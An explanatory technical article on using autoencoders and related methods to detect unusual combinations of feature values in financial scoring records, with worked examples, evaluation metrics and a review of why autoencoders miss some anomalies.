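# Autoencoder-based anomaly detection for unusual input combinations in production scoring

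## What makes an input unusual when every value in it is ordinary?

Anomaly detection is the search for items in a dataset that do not fit the pattern of the rest. Foorthuis (2020), in *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies*, traces the practice back to Bernoulli in 1777. For most of the time since then, statisticians looked for odd observations mainly to discard them or limit their influence. Anomalies did not become important for finding unwanted behaviour, such as intrusions into computer systems, until the late 1980s.

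Banks, insurers and payment firms can use the same idea to guard a scoring model, which turns a record into a decision score. The record is one row of a table, with numerical features such as income and categorical ones such as occupation. The score might be the probability that an applicant will default or that a card payment is fraudulent. In *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 57% of the financial firms surveyed had AI for fraud detection at pilot stage or beyond, and 54% had it for credit risk modelling.

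A scoring model will produce a score for any record in the right format, however little that record resembles its training data. One remedy is to let the system abstain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which a separate model filters records before they reach the predictor. In production scoring, that separate model is an anomaly detector. It learns what is normal from reference data, such as the scoring model's own training records, and gives each incoming record a number for how much it differs from that data. Under rules the firm sets, a record with a low number goes on to the scoring model, one with a higher number waits for human review, and the system may refuse one with an extreme number outright. A refused record gets no automatic score, but what happens to the applicant afterwards is a separate decision.

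A firm can add a separate detector to a scoring model that it already runs, or bought from a vendor, without retraining anything, and staff can see which component stopped a record. The drawback of this separation, as Hendrickx and colleagues point out, is that the detector has no information about the scoring model's mistakes. Suppose that half of all self-employed applicants with a certain income and a certain debt default. The scoring model can do no better than chance on them, but if the reference data contain thousands of such people, the detector will pass every one, because it measures how novel a record is rather than how hard it is to score.

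### Values and combinations

The simplest guard on incoming data is a range check, which sets lower and upper limits for one feature or lists the permitted values for a category. It catches a person whose recorded height is 246 cm but misses a ten-year-old whose recorded height is 180 cm, because each of the child's values is common and only the combination is unusual. An analyst who inspects one column at a time would miss this anomaly too. Both examples come from Foorthuis, who sorts anomalies partly by whether a single feature is enough to reveal them.

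Categories can clash in the same way. Foorthuis (2021), in *A Typology of Data Anomalies*, gives the example of a dog with the attributes male, puppy and pregnant. Numbers and categories can also clash with each other. For example, "retired" is a common entry under occupation, but it is unusual beside an age of 24. *ADBench* (2022), a benchmark for anomaly detectors, calls records of this kind dependency anomalies. It creates artificial ones by fitting a statistical model of how the features depend on one another, then removing the dependence and generating each feature independently. *uLEAD-TabPFN* (2026), a recent detector for tabular data, similarly defines an anomaly as a record that violates the dependencies among its variables.

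Some forbidden combinations are easy to state as rules, such as a job start date earlier than the person's date of birth. But a record with 50 features has 1,225 pairs of features and 19,600 triples, and many of the relationships among them are matters of degree that no analyst would think to list. This is why a model that learns the relationships from data is appealing.

### A worked example

Suppose an applicant's income and the total credit limit on their existing cards have a correlation of 0.9, so people with high incomes nearly always have high limits. Both features are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a value of 2 is two standard deviations above the average. One application is (2, 2), a high income with a high limit. Another is (2, −2), a high income with a very low limit.

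A range check that accepts any value between −3 and 3 passes both (2, 2) and (2, −2), and tightening the range does not help. To reject (2, −2), the check has to reject either an income of 2 or a limit of −2. Rejecting an income of 2 also rejects (2, 2), and rejecting a limit of −2 also rejects (−2, −2), the equally ordinary record of someone with a low income and a matching low limit.

The Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, does separate them. It measures how far a record lies from the average record, taking account of how much the data vary in that direction. In symbols, its square is

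D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the record written as a column of numbers, μ is the column of feature means, and the raised T turns a column into a row. Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, shrinks distances along directions in which the data spread widely and stretches them along directions in which the data hardly vary. For two standardised features with correlation ρ, the formula reduces to

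D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.9 the denominator is 0.19. The record (2, 2) gives (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19, or about 4.2. For (2, −2) the middle term changes sign, and the result is (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19, which is 80.

On a plain scatter plot the two points are equally far from the centre, about 2.8 units. They differ in how well the limit agrees with the income. Given an income of 2, the best guess for the limit is 1.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. A limit of 2 is less than half a standard deviation above that guess, while a limit of −2 is nearly nine below it. If the two features jointly follow a normal distribution, about 12% of records are at least as unusual as (2, 2), and fewer than one in a hundred million billion are at least as unusual as (2, −2). The second figure is not a literal estimate for real data, because real incomes have much heavier tails than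 a normal distribution.

The method is limited because it describes a whole population with one average and one set of straight-line relationships, and it has no natural way to include a category such as occupation. Anomalies in the reference data, known as contamination, also distort its distances. If one reference record in twenty sat at (2, −2), for example, the squared distance of that point would fall from 80 to about 15. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress a record and rebuild it, can also learn curved relationships. Its usual anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the difference between the record and the rebuilt version.

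### Four explanations for the same score

Why might an applicant with a high income and a tiny credit limit turn up at all?

Data errors can be numerous but small, which makes them hard to find. Equifax, a large US credit reporting company, changed its code in 2022 and then sold wrong credit scores to third parties. According to American Banker, more than 600,000 consumers had scores at least 10 points too low, and for 139,000 the drop was 25 points or more. A score that is 25 points too low is still plausible, and a shift that small barely changes how the score relates to the rest of the record. An anomaly detector at a lender would probably have missed most of these errors. It has a better chance of catching another fault at Equifax. The CFPB (2025), the US consumer finance regulator, found that the company had in numerous instances wrongly deleted bankruptcies from consumers' files or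 failed to delete them. The absence of a bankruptcy is an ordinary value, but other entries in the file may be inconsistent with it.

A record can also be unusual because it accurately describes a rare kind of person. A surgeon who immigrated last month has a high income and almost no local credit history, a combination that few people in the reference data share. With enough features, a good part of any population is unusual in some respect. Twenty features make 190 pairs, and if a check on each pair flagged 0.5% of normal people independently of the other checks, about 61% of them would set off at least one. Real features carry overlapping information, so the actual figure is lower, but still well above 0.5%.

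The population may also be changing. If the lender has begun to advertise to new arrivals, it will receive hundreds of records like the surgeon's. Payments are changing in this way now, as AI agents make purchases for customers. FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* explains that a burst of transactions within seconds used to indicate fraud because no human can make them that fast, but an authorised agent can. The Paypers reports that Riskified tested the checkout inside ChatGPT and found that the transactions lacked 34% of the data that fraud models typically use. FICO and Riskified both sell fraud software and have an interest in the problem looking large, but it is plausible that a legitimate purchase would arrive with blank fields and timing that the reference data never contained.

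The remaining possibility is that somebody built the record to get a particular result. Often the person simply lies, as when an applicant inflates their income but forgets that the credit limit should match. A less familiar method uses a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the scoring model and that a chosen input pattern, called the trigger, switches on. The trigger might be a particular combination of job title, loan term and amount requested. An applicant who enters it on the form gets approved when they would otherwise fail, while everyone else receives normal scores.

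Loans are a common example in this literature. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, imagine an adversary who wants a loan and slightly changes one or a few features so that the model predicts repayment. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that outsources the training of its loan classifier to a dishonest provider. The provider then sells customers a service that identifies which small changes, perhaps to the last digits of the requested amount, will guarantee approval. The bank cannot detect this by testing accuracy on held-out data, because the altered applications are too rare to appear there. The scenario deserves attention because outside suppliers are common. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a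 third of all AI use cases came from third parties.

Analysts cannot tell the cause from the score, because the typing error, the surgeon, the new customer group and the liar can all sit at (2, −2) and so all score 80. Foorthuis deliberately leaves causes out of the classification of anomalies because analysts usually cannot determine them. Yet the right response depends on the cause. A clerk can correct a typing error and an underwriter can assess the surgeon, but a population shift calls for new reference data and perhaps a new scoring model, and manipulation calls for an investigation.

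### Counting hits and errors

A detector gives each record an anomaly score, such as the squared Mahalanobis distance. The firm chooses a threshold, and the detector flags any record that scores above it. In the two-feature example, again assuming a normal distribution, a threshold of 9.2 flags 1% of normal records and one of 13.8 flags 0.1%. A firm that wants to hold some records and refuse others needs two thresholds.

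To judge a detector, one needs records whose true nature is known. Suppose that 10,000 applications arrive, that 50 of them are manipulated, and that manipulation is what the firm wants to find. These invented counts show one possible result:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Manipulated records | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Normal records | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

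Recall is the share of sought-after records that the detector flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of normal records that it flags, 199 out of 9,950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged records that are sought after, 40 out of 239, or about 17%. All three depend on what counts as a hit. The surgeon and the applicant with the dropped zero are both false positives in this table, but a data quality team would count flagging the applicant as a success.

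Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but usually lowers recall too. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers mostly report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal record, with ties counting as half. It is 50% for guessing and 100% when every anomaly scores higher than every normal record.

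A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. If the flags in the table were the only scores, 1 for flagged and 0 for passed, the AUROC would be 89%, but five out of every six alarms would be false. AUROC does not depend on how rare the anomalies are. If 5 of the 10,000 applications were manipulated instead of 50, the recall, false positive rate and AUROC could all stay the same while precision fell to about 2%.

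## How does an autoencoder score a record?

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns a record x into a shorter list of numbers z, called the code, and the decoder turns z into a rebuilt record x̂ with as many features as the original. Training adjusts both halves to bring x̂ as close to x as possible on average across the reference data. The records need no labels such as normal or fraudulent, because training compares each rebuilt record with its original. Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, credits the idea to David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams in 1986.

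A trained autoencoder accurately rebuilds records that resemble the reference data, and usually does badly on others. Michelucci trained one on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, then gave it 10,000 new digits and a single picture of a shoe. The shoe had the largest reconstruction error, at 0.062. The next largest error, 0.022, was for a badly drawn digit that could be a 4 or an unfinished 9. Few anomalies in a loan book are as obvious as the shoe. A table also needs more preparation than a set of images, because its columns mix units and types.

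### Encoding and scaling the features

*AnoMATE* (Sattarov, Baudisch and Steinbuß, 2026), published by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, describes a full pipeline for financial tables. The software first separates the columns by type. It converts dates to a number of days from a reference date, and true or false to 1 or 0. It replaces a missing number with a filler value and treats a missing category as a category of its own. It then rescales the numerical features, since otherwise an income in euros would outweigh an age in years. A firm must apply the same conversions, with the same constants, to every live record.

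Categories must also be converted to numbers, usually by one-hot encoding, which replaces a feature with one column per category and puts a 1 in the column for the record's category and a 0 in the others. An occupation field with 200 possible values becomes 200 columns. An embedding instead gives each category a short list of numbers, which training adjusts along with the rest of the network. When Sattarov and colleagues replaced one-hot columns with embeddings, their network needed 40% to 47% fewer adjustable parameters on three public datasets, and detection hardly changed. In a test on artificial data, the reduction appeared once the features had about 200 categories in total.

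Changing the encoding does not make a weak detector accurate. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Auditing Data and Impact of Categorical Encodings* (Chawda, Grimm and Kloft, 2022) compared encodings on car insurance claims. On 1,000 claims, an autoencoder-based detector had an AUROC of 58.1% with one-hot columns and 55.9% with a plain number for each category. On 268,255 synthetic claims with 1,171 distinct category values, the AUROC was 52.5% with one-hot columns and 53.4% with plain numbers. All four figures are close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

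### Compressing and rebuilding

Take the two standardised features from the earlier example, income and total credit limit, with a correlation of 0.9. The simplest autoencoder for them has a single unit in the middle and only linear functions, so it must describe both features with one number. The best choice is their sum, multiplied by some constant. The decoder then does best by returning the average of the two values in both positions:

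x̂₁ = x̂₂ = (x₁ + x₂) / 2

mean squared error = (x₁ − x₂)² / 4

The autoencoder reconstructs the record (2, 2) exactly, with an error of 0. It reconstructs (2, −2), whose features average 0, as (0, 0). Each feature is off by 2, so the mean squared error is 4. The average error for normal data is (1 − 0.9) / 2, or 0.05, so the error of (2, −2) is 80 times the average.

This small network is equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest. The equivalence holds when the encoder and decoder are linear, the loss is squared error and the features have a mean of 0. *PCAE* (2026) credits Bourlard and Kamp (1988) and Baldi and Hornik (1989) with discovering the link. *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (Plaut, 2018) explains that, with several units in the middle, the network's weights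 span the same space as the leading components but don't match them one by one.

The squared Mahalanobis distance of (2, −2) was also 80, because that record lies entirely along the direction the autoencoder discards. The Mahalanobis distance also counts deviations along the direction the autoencoder keeps, but the reconstruction error does not, so even an extreme record such as (10, 10) gets an error of 0.

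The narrow layer, or bottleneck, makes the network learn how features depend on each other. With two units in the middle, the encoder could pass both values straight through, and every record, including (2, −2), would have an error of 0. One unit can't pass both values through, so if income and limit were independent, even the best network would leave an average error of 0.5, because neither value helps to rebuild the other. At a correlation of 0.9, the average falls to 0.05. Training reduces the error, and in a narrow network most of the available reduction comes from relationships among the features.

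Relationships between inputs are often nonlinear. For example, credit limits might rise with income only up to a cap, a pattern that a straight line fits poorly. Practical autoencoders therefore use several layers with nonlinear functions between them. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) gives a mathematical case in which a nonlinear autoencoder can find a hidden direction in the data that a linear one cannot.

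If the middle layer is too wide, the network can copy its input, but if it is too narrow, the network reproduces even normal records incorrectly. With only 8 units in that layer, Michelucci's network turned a handwritten 4 into a 9. Sattarov and colleagues estimate a suitable width from the distances between each record and its two nearest neighbours, which indicate in how many independent directions the data vary. Their estimates of 9 and 2 for two datasets were close to the best widths they found by trial. For a third dataset, where they could run the calculation only on a sample, the estimate was 1 and the best width was 16.

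### Measuring the error

For a numerical feature, the error is the squared difference between the actual and rebuilt values. For a categorical feature, the decoder gives a probability to every category, and the usual error is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual category. A probability of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. If the rest of a record describes a 24-year-old and the decoder gives "retired" a probability of 0.001, the error on occupation is 6.9. The simplest score adds everything up:

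score = Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)² over numerical features + Σ −ln p̂ⱼ(xⱼ) over categorical features

where p̂ⱼ(xⱼ) is the probability that the decoder gives to the record's actual category for feature j.

The two sums are on different scales. A category with a probability of 0.01 adds as much to the score as a number more than two standard deviations off. *Variational Autoencoder with Arbitrary Conditioning* (2018) reports that cross-entropy penalised wrong categories much more than wrong numbers, so it used a blend of 80% squared error and 20% cross-entropy for categories. *Robust Variational Autoencoders for Outlier Detection and Repair of Mixed-Type Data* (Eduardo, Nazábal and colleagues, 2019) describes the opposite problem. Its baseline model scores numbers by probability density and categories by probability, and numerical features often dominate the total. Which type dominates therefore depends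 on the loss function, and a firm has to check this on its own data.

Some developers apply squared error to the one-hot columns instead of using cross-entropy. A confident wrong guess then adds 2 to the error, because two columns are each off by 1. Stocksieker, Pommeret and Charpentier (2024), in *Boarding for ISS*, show that this loss also favours common categories. If 1% of applicants are divers, a network that never predicts "diver" is right in that column 99% of the time. The loss therefore barely penalises it for failing to learn what divers look like, and real divers may get high scores. Their balanced loss gives more weight to errors on rare categories and divides each feature's total by its number of categories. It worked better on imbalanced data, especially when training stopped early. Cross-entropy did not solve the problem in their tests.

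Scaling also changes the relative weight of numerical features. If the credit limit is scaled to a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, errors on it count four times as much, so the single unit encodes the limit more accurately and the income less accurately. The average squared error on income rises from 0.05 to 0.13, while the error on the limit, converted back to its original scale, falls from 0.05 to 0.007.

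Analysts can correct such imbalances with explicit weights. *Conditional-Independence-Regularized Distributional Autoencoders for Mixed-Type Data* (2026) weights numerical and categorical losses separately and suggests tuning the weights on validation data. *Distributional Balancing with Machine Learning for Clinical Trial Augmentation Using Real-World Data* (2026) instead trains one network for each of three data types and another on their combined codes. It keeps only the records that pass on all four errors, so a large sum of numerical errors cannot hide an odd category.

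### Setting the threshold

To interpret an error of 4, the firm needs to know what errors normal records produce, so it sets aside some normal records before training and scores them afterwards. The training records are unsuitable because the network may rebuild them better than new ones, which would make the threshold too low. If the firm has 10,000 held-out records and accepts a false positive rate of 2%, it sorts their errors and puts the threshold just below the 200th largest. In the linear example, if the features follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 0.33 flags 1% of normal records, and the error of (2, −2) is 12 times the threshold.

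This procedure controls false alarms but does not measure recall, since it uses no anomalies. It also stops working when the population changes, so the firm has to update the threshold. Michelucci also warns that networks with different architectures can produce different errors for the same records and so pick out different outliers. Averaging the errors of several networks makes the results more stable, and the firm would then set its threshold on the average.

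### Denoising, variational and masked models

A denoising autoencoder has a harder training task, because it must reconstruct each original record from a version in which some values have been corrupted. The network can no longer succeed by copying its input, since the copy would include the corrupted values. If a record has an income of 2 and its limit has been corrupted to −2, the network has to infer from the other features that the limit was probably near 1.8. Sattarov, Herurkar and Hees (2023), in *Explaining Anomalies using Denoising Autoencoders for Financial Tabular Data*, found that with too much added noise the network rebuilt clean values poorly, and with too little it did not learn to correct errors.

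A variational autoencoder changes the code. For each record, the encoder produces a probability distribution over codes, usually a normal distribution with its own mean and spread, and the decoder works from a random draw. Training minimises

loss = −E[ln p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where E is an average over draws of z. The first term is the reconstruction error, expressed as how improbable the record is given the code. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the record's code distribution q(z | x) is from a fixed standard distribution p(z). It limits how much the code can reveal about any single record, so it restricts the network in addition to the narrow layer. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in NSL-KDD Using β-VAE* (2026), which looks for intrusions in network traffic, multiplies this second term by an adjustable factor β.

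Eduardo and colleagues extended the variational design to handle errors in the reference data. Their model estimates the probability π that each cell's value is clean. A cell with a low π has little influence on training, so the network does not learn to reproduce it. The cell's anomaly score is −ln π, which avoids the problem of scale because it means the same thing for numbers and categories.

Masked-feature models hide values during scoring as well as during training, so the network cannot copy a hidden value to its output, however wide its layers are. One example is masked cell modelling, which Yin and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) describes the model as hiding different sets of features, predicting them from the visible ones and averaging the errors. In the two-feature example, if the model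 hides the limit of (2, −2), it predicts a limit of 1.8 from the income alone. The squared error is 14.4, compared with 0.04 for (2, 2) and an average of 0.19 for normal records.

*Masked Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Liang and Xie, 2026) tested this idea on artificial records with 40 yes-or-no features. In a normal record, one coin flip sets all 40 features, and each then has an 8% chance of switching. In an anomalous record, one chosen feature tends to take the opposite value from the others. That feature is still "yes" half the time, so a check on it alone would find nothing. The score is the average of −ln p over the hidden features, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true value. A perfect model would give the altered feature an average score of about 2.3, against 0.28 in normal records. As expected, scores rose with the share of anomalous records.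 On a set of vehicle claims, AUROC first rose as the model hid more features, then fell when too few remained to predict from.

### Finding the wrong value

The total score is a sum over features, so a reviewer can see how much each feature contributes. The dashboard in AnoMATE lists every feature's reported value, the value the network predicted and the error. If a record reports "retired" but the network predicted "student", and the error is large, the reviewer can check that feature first.

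These lists can mislead. The linear autoencoder rebuilds (2, −2) as (0, 0) and gives both features an error of 4, even if the income is correct and only the limit is wrong. The result is worse with unequal scaling. In the version where the limit has a standard deviation of 2, an applicant with an average income and an average limit is still (0, 0). If a clerk mistypes the limit as −4, the rebuilt record is about (−1.5, −3.3), because the single unit follows the limit. The squared error is 2.4 on the income, which is correct, and only 0.5 on the limit, which is wrong. *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (2019) warns that a large error on one feature may come from an anomaly in another.

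One remedy uses Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a result among the players who contributed to it. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) takes the features with the largest errors and calculates how much each input value contributed to each feature's rebuilt value. In the clerk's case, this would trace the low expected income to the mistyped limit.

The 2023 study by Sattarov and colleagues, which the Bundesbank also published, used a denoising autoencoder to try to get cleaner errors from the network itself. The method converts each cell's error to a confidence between 0 and 1 that the cell is wrong. For a category, this is 1 minus the probability of the reported value, and for a number it is 1 − exp(−(x − x̂)²). Three of the study's four datasets were public: credit card defaults in Taiwan, online payments and personal incomes. The researchers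 corrupted 3% of the records in each of these, changing up to half of a record's features. They added random noise with a spread of three to five standard deviations to numbers, and replaced categories with other categories or misspelt ones. The fourth dataset, on the holdings of investment funds, already contained real reporting errors and their corrections.

The table gives the mean average precision for finding wrong cells, which is higher when wrong cells rank above correct ones. Each entry shows the result for categorical features, then for numerical ones.

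| Dataset | Each column checked alone | Plain autoencoder, clean training data | Denoising autoencoder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Card defaults | 53.9% / 44.4% | 61.5% / 47.6% | 81.8% / 61.7% |
| Personal incomes | 19.2% / 62.6% | 26.2% / 49.3% | 54.4% / 52.8% |
| Online payments | 32.5% / 81.9% | 44.5% / 51.0% | 76.6% / 78.4% |
| Fund holdings | 0.1% / 8.3% | 1.2% / 3.9% | 4.5% / 9.8% |

The denoising autoencoder beat the plain one throughout. Sattarov and colleagues believe that a plain autoencoder also produces high errors on correct cells near the wrong one, as in the clerk's example. Training on clean data also helped. On the card default data, a plain autoencoder found corrupted records with 81% precision after training on clean data and 65% after training on data that contained anomalies.

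But checking each column alone worked best for numbers in two of the datasets. The researchers suspect that some of those features carry little information about the others. The size of the noise probably matters too, since shifting a value by several standard deviations often makes it unusual by itself. Every method did badly on the fund holdings, the only dataset with real errors, though the denoising network improved notably when its training included real errors as well as artificial noise.

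### From accounting entries to loan records

An early use of autoencoders in finance already relied on the distinction between unusual values and unusual combinations. In *Detection of Anomalies in Large-Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks*, Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2017) looked for suspicious journal entries, the individual postings in a company's books. They called an entry with a rare value a global anomaly and one with a rare combination of common values a local anomaly. Auditors told them that global anomalies were often errors, and considered local anomalies a higher fraud risk because people who commit fraud try to imitate regular activity. The paper's score combined the reconstruction error, which was meant to catch unusual combinations, with a separate term for how often each value occurred.

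The researchers took a year of entries from each of two accounting systems and inserted about 100 artificial anomalies into each set. One-hot encoding turned the 6 features of the first set into 401 columns, which the network compressed into three units. The researchers considered only networks that caught every inserted anomaly. In the first set, a network with one hidden layer flagged 19,233 of the 307,457 entries, while one with 17 hidden layers flagged 482, of which about one in five was an inserted anomaly. In the second set, the deepest network flagged 1,080 entries, of which about one in eleven was an inserted anomaly. Some of the other flags were useful, such as customers invoiced in an unusual currency and irregular rental payments. However, the inserted combinations never occurred in the original data, which made them easier to find than combinations that are only rare.

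Nearly a decade later, Sattarov and colleagues tested AnoMATE on a much larger scale. Their main test used AnaCredit, a dataset of individual loans to companies and other legal entities, with 123 features in the German portion. They trained on about 8 million records from February 2026, leaving out known anomalies, and tested on about 8 million from March. AnoMATE's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.353, compared with 0.281 for a standard autoencoder. Random guessing would score roughly the share of anomalies in the test data, and anomalies made up 2.8% of the dataset.

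On a public set of vehicle insurance claims, the autoencoder also came first but scored only 0.144. Guessing would have scored about 0.11, because the test set contained all the fraudulent claims and half of the normal ones. The fraudulent claims evidently looked much like honest ones. The AnaCredit result is far stronger, but its labels came from the Bundesbank's own rule-based validation checks. The autoencoder was therefore finding errors that existing rules already catch, and the test could not measure how many others it would find.

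## Why do autoencoders miss some anomalies?

Training lowers an autoencoder's reconstruction error on the reference data, but the loss function does not require the high error on anomalies that users rely on to detect them. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that a linear autoencoder perfectly reconstructs some records arbitrarily far from the data, and they find similar failures in nonlinear networks.

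### Perfect reconstruction far from the data

The linear autoencoder in the two-feature example exactly rebuilds any record whose two values are equal, so (6, 6) has a reconstruction error of 0. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is (36 − 64.8 + 36) / 0.19, or about 38. If the features follow a normal distribution, only about one record in 170 million is at least that unusual, but no record in the reference data has a lower reconstruction error.

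The general proof is short. Suppose a linear autoencoder compresses n standardised features into d numbers. Once fully trained, it keeps the same d directions as PCA, and these span a flat surface, or plane. Let the columns of a matrix V be those directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Then VᵀV = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. The rebuilt version of a record x is

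x̂ = VVᵀx

Now choose any list c of d numbers and construct the record a = Vc, which lies on the plane. Its rebuilt version is

VVᵀ(Vc) = V(VᵀV)c = Vc = a

so its error is 0. The numbers in c can be as large as one likes. Starting at the edge of the data and moving outward along the plane, one can get any distance away from every reference record while the error stays at 0. In the running example, V has one column, about (0.71, 0.71), and a c of about 8.5 gives (6, 6).

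This is out-of-range reconstruction, and a range check would catch (6, 6) because neither value lies between −3 and 3. But with more features, a record can be far out on the plane while each of its values stays within range. For example, suppose there are ten pairs of features like income and limit, each with a correlation of 0.9 and independent of the other pairs. An autoencoder with ten units in its middle layer keeps one number per pair. A record with the value 2.5 in all 20 positions passes the range check and has an error of 0, although its squared Mahalanobis distance is about 66, compared with an average of 20 for normal records.

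### What changes in a nonlinear network

Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns 0 for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders with one unit in the middle layer on artificial two-feature data. After training on a single cluster, a ReLU network almost perfectly reconstructed points in an area well outside the data, with lower errors than in much of the area the normal records occupied. When the data followed a curve, the low-error area continued in a straight line past the end of the data. This also happened with a deeper network.

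A ReLU autoencoder probably misses some distant anomalies because it acts as a linear function far from the training data. Each ReLU unit switches on or off at a particular boundary, and far enough out there are no more boundaries to cross. The network can then fail as a linear autoencoder does, although its error can rise slowly with distance instead of staying at 0, because the encoder and decoder may not match exactly in that region.

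The older sigmoid function is an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, so the network's output can't keep growing with its input. A sigmoid network fitted the single cluster well, and its error rose beyond the ends of the data. Sigmoids are therefore safer in this respect, but deep networks that use them are hard to train because the training signal shrinks from layer to layer.

### The gap between clusters

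With two clusters, the sigmoid network failed between them instead, in a band where the curves it had fitted to each cluster overlapped. Errors in this band were lower than those of many normal records. A ReLU network also rebuilt records well in part of the gap.

For a lender, the clusters might be two products, such as personal loans of around €5,000 over two years and mortgages of around €200,000 over 25 years. A request for €100,000 over 13 years lies about halfway between them. An autoencoder that joins the two groups with a line will reconstruct this request well even if the lender has never made such a loan. A range check won't flag it, because both values lie between the usual extremes. The Mahalanobis distance won't flag it either if the two groups are equally large, because the average loan then falls in the gap and a record there scores close to 0.

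### How serious is this on real data?

Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder with two units in its middle layer on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They used the decoder to turn codes into artificial images, then passed each image through the whole network. One image resembled none of the three digits, but its reconstruction error was only 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the training image with the lowest error.

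The researchers searched for this image, and a decoder's own output is probably easier to rebuild than a real picture. The result proves that low-error regions exist but does not measure how often real anomalies fall into them. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the network in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* and treated the other seven digits as anomalies. The network was still a useful detector, with an AUROC of 86.6%. In a version with more units in the middle layer, errors were large for 8s but small for 1s, probably because a 1 is close to the shapes that fall between the normal digits.

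In Bouman and Heskes's experiments, the failures also depended on which digits counted as normal and on the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights. Some low-error regions disappeared after one epoch (a pass through the training data) and reappeared after the next. Two firms with the same data and software could therefore end up with detectors that miss different anomalies.

### Does the network simply copy its input?

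A common explanation is the "identity shortcut", in which the network learns to copy whatever it receives. According to *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026), a systematic analysis by You and colleagues found that common network types are prone to this problem. *BoRAD* (2026) attributes the shortcut to excess capacity. A narrower middle layer would solve the problem if excess capacity were the only cause.

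Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, argue that an autoencoder cannot copy every input if its middle layer is less than half as wide as the layers on either side. Narrowing the middle layer helped in their tests. On chest X-rays, AUROC rose from 60.5% with 128 units to 72.9% with 4, then fell to 66.5% with 1. But narrow networks still rebuilt some abnormal regions. The network that Bouman and Heskes trained on 4s, 5s and 7s had only two units in its middle layer, so an ability to copy every input cannot explain its failure either.

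*Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) describes an autoencoder trained only on handwritten digits. It rebuilt a plain black image and characters from other alphabets but failed to rebuild a picture of a shirt, so it had not simply learned to copy every input.

The most relevant case for tabular data is from particle physics. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) used eight numerical features to describe simulated jets, which are sprays of particles. It trained an autoencoder on jets from known processes and tested whether the network could detect jets that contained dark matter. The AUROC was close to 50% with six units in the middle layer, and narrower layers, down to two units, gave similar results. Detection improved early in training, then fell to near guessing as the network got better at reconstructing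 normal jets.

These results favour Yamaç and colleagues' broader explanation that the network can reproduce too wide a range of records. Besides the normal data, it may reproduce records past their edge or in the gaps between groups, and in the extreme case it copies every record. Too little capacity instead causes false alarms on normal groups that the network cannot represent. Anomalies in the reference data can also cause misses, because the network learns to reproduce them during training.

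### Scoring the code as well

The record (6, 6) has a normal reconstruction but an abnormal code. If the code is the sum of the two features, its value is 12, more than six standard deviations from the average. Bouman and Heskes describe several methods that use the code. Denouden and colleagues add the Mahalanobis distance of the code to the loss, while Zong and colleagues model the codes as a mixture of normal distributions and look for codes in low-density regions.

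In the linear example, the code accounts for the whole squared distance of (6, 6), since 12² / 3.8 is about 38. The record (2, −2) has an ordinary code of 0 but a large reconstruction error, so the two measures catch different anomalies.

A nonlinear network can give many different records the same code, and Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that distances and densities among the codes do not always reveal anomalies. Distance from a single average can also miss anomalies between clusters, because the average may lie there too. A mixture model can represent the clusters separately if it fits them well.

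### Rebuilding from stored examples

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, added a memory of typical normal codes to the autoencoder. The network compares a record's code with the stored codes and passes a weighted mixture of the most similar ones to the decoder. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the mixture cannot lie beyond the outermost stored codes. If those codes resemble the reference data, the network cannot produce the code it would need to rebuild (6, 6).

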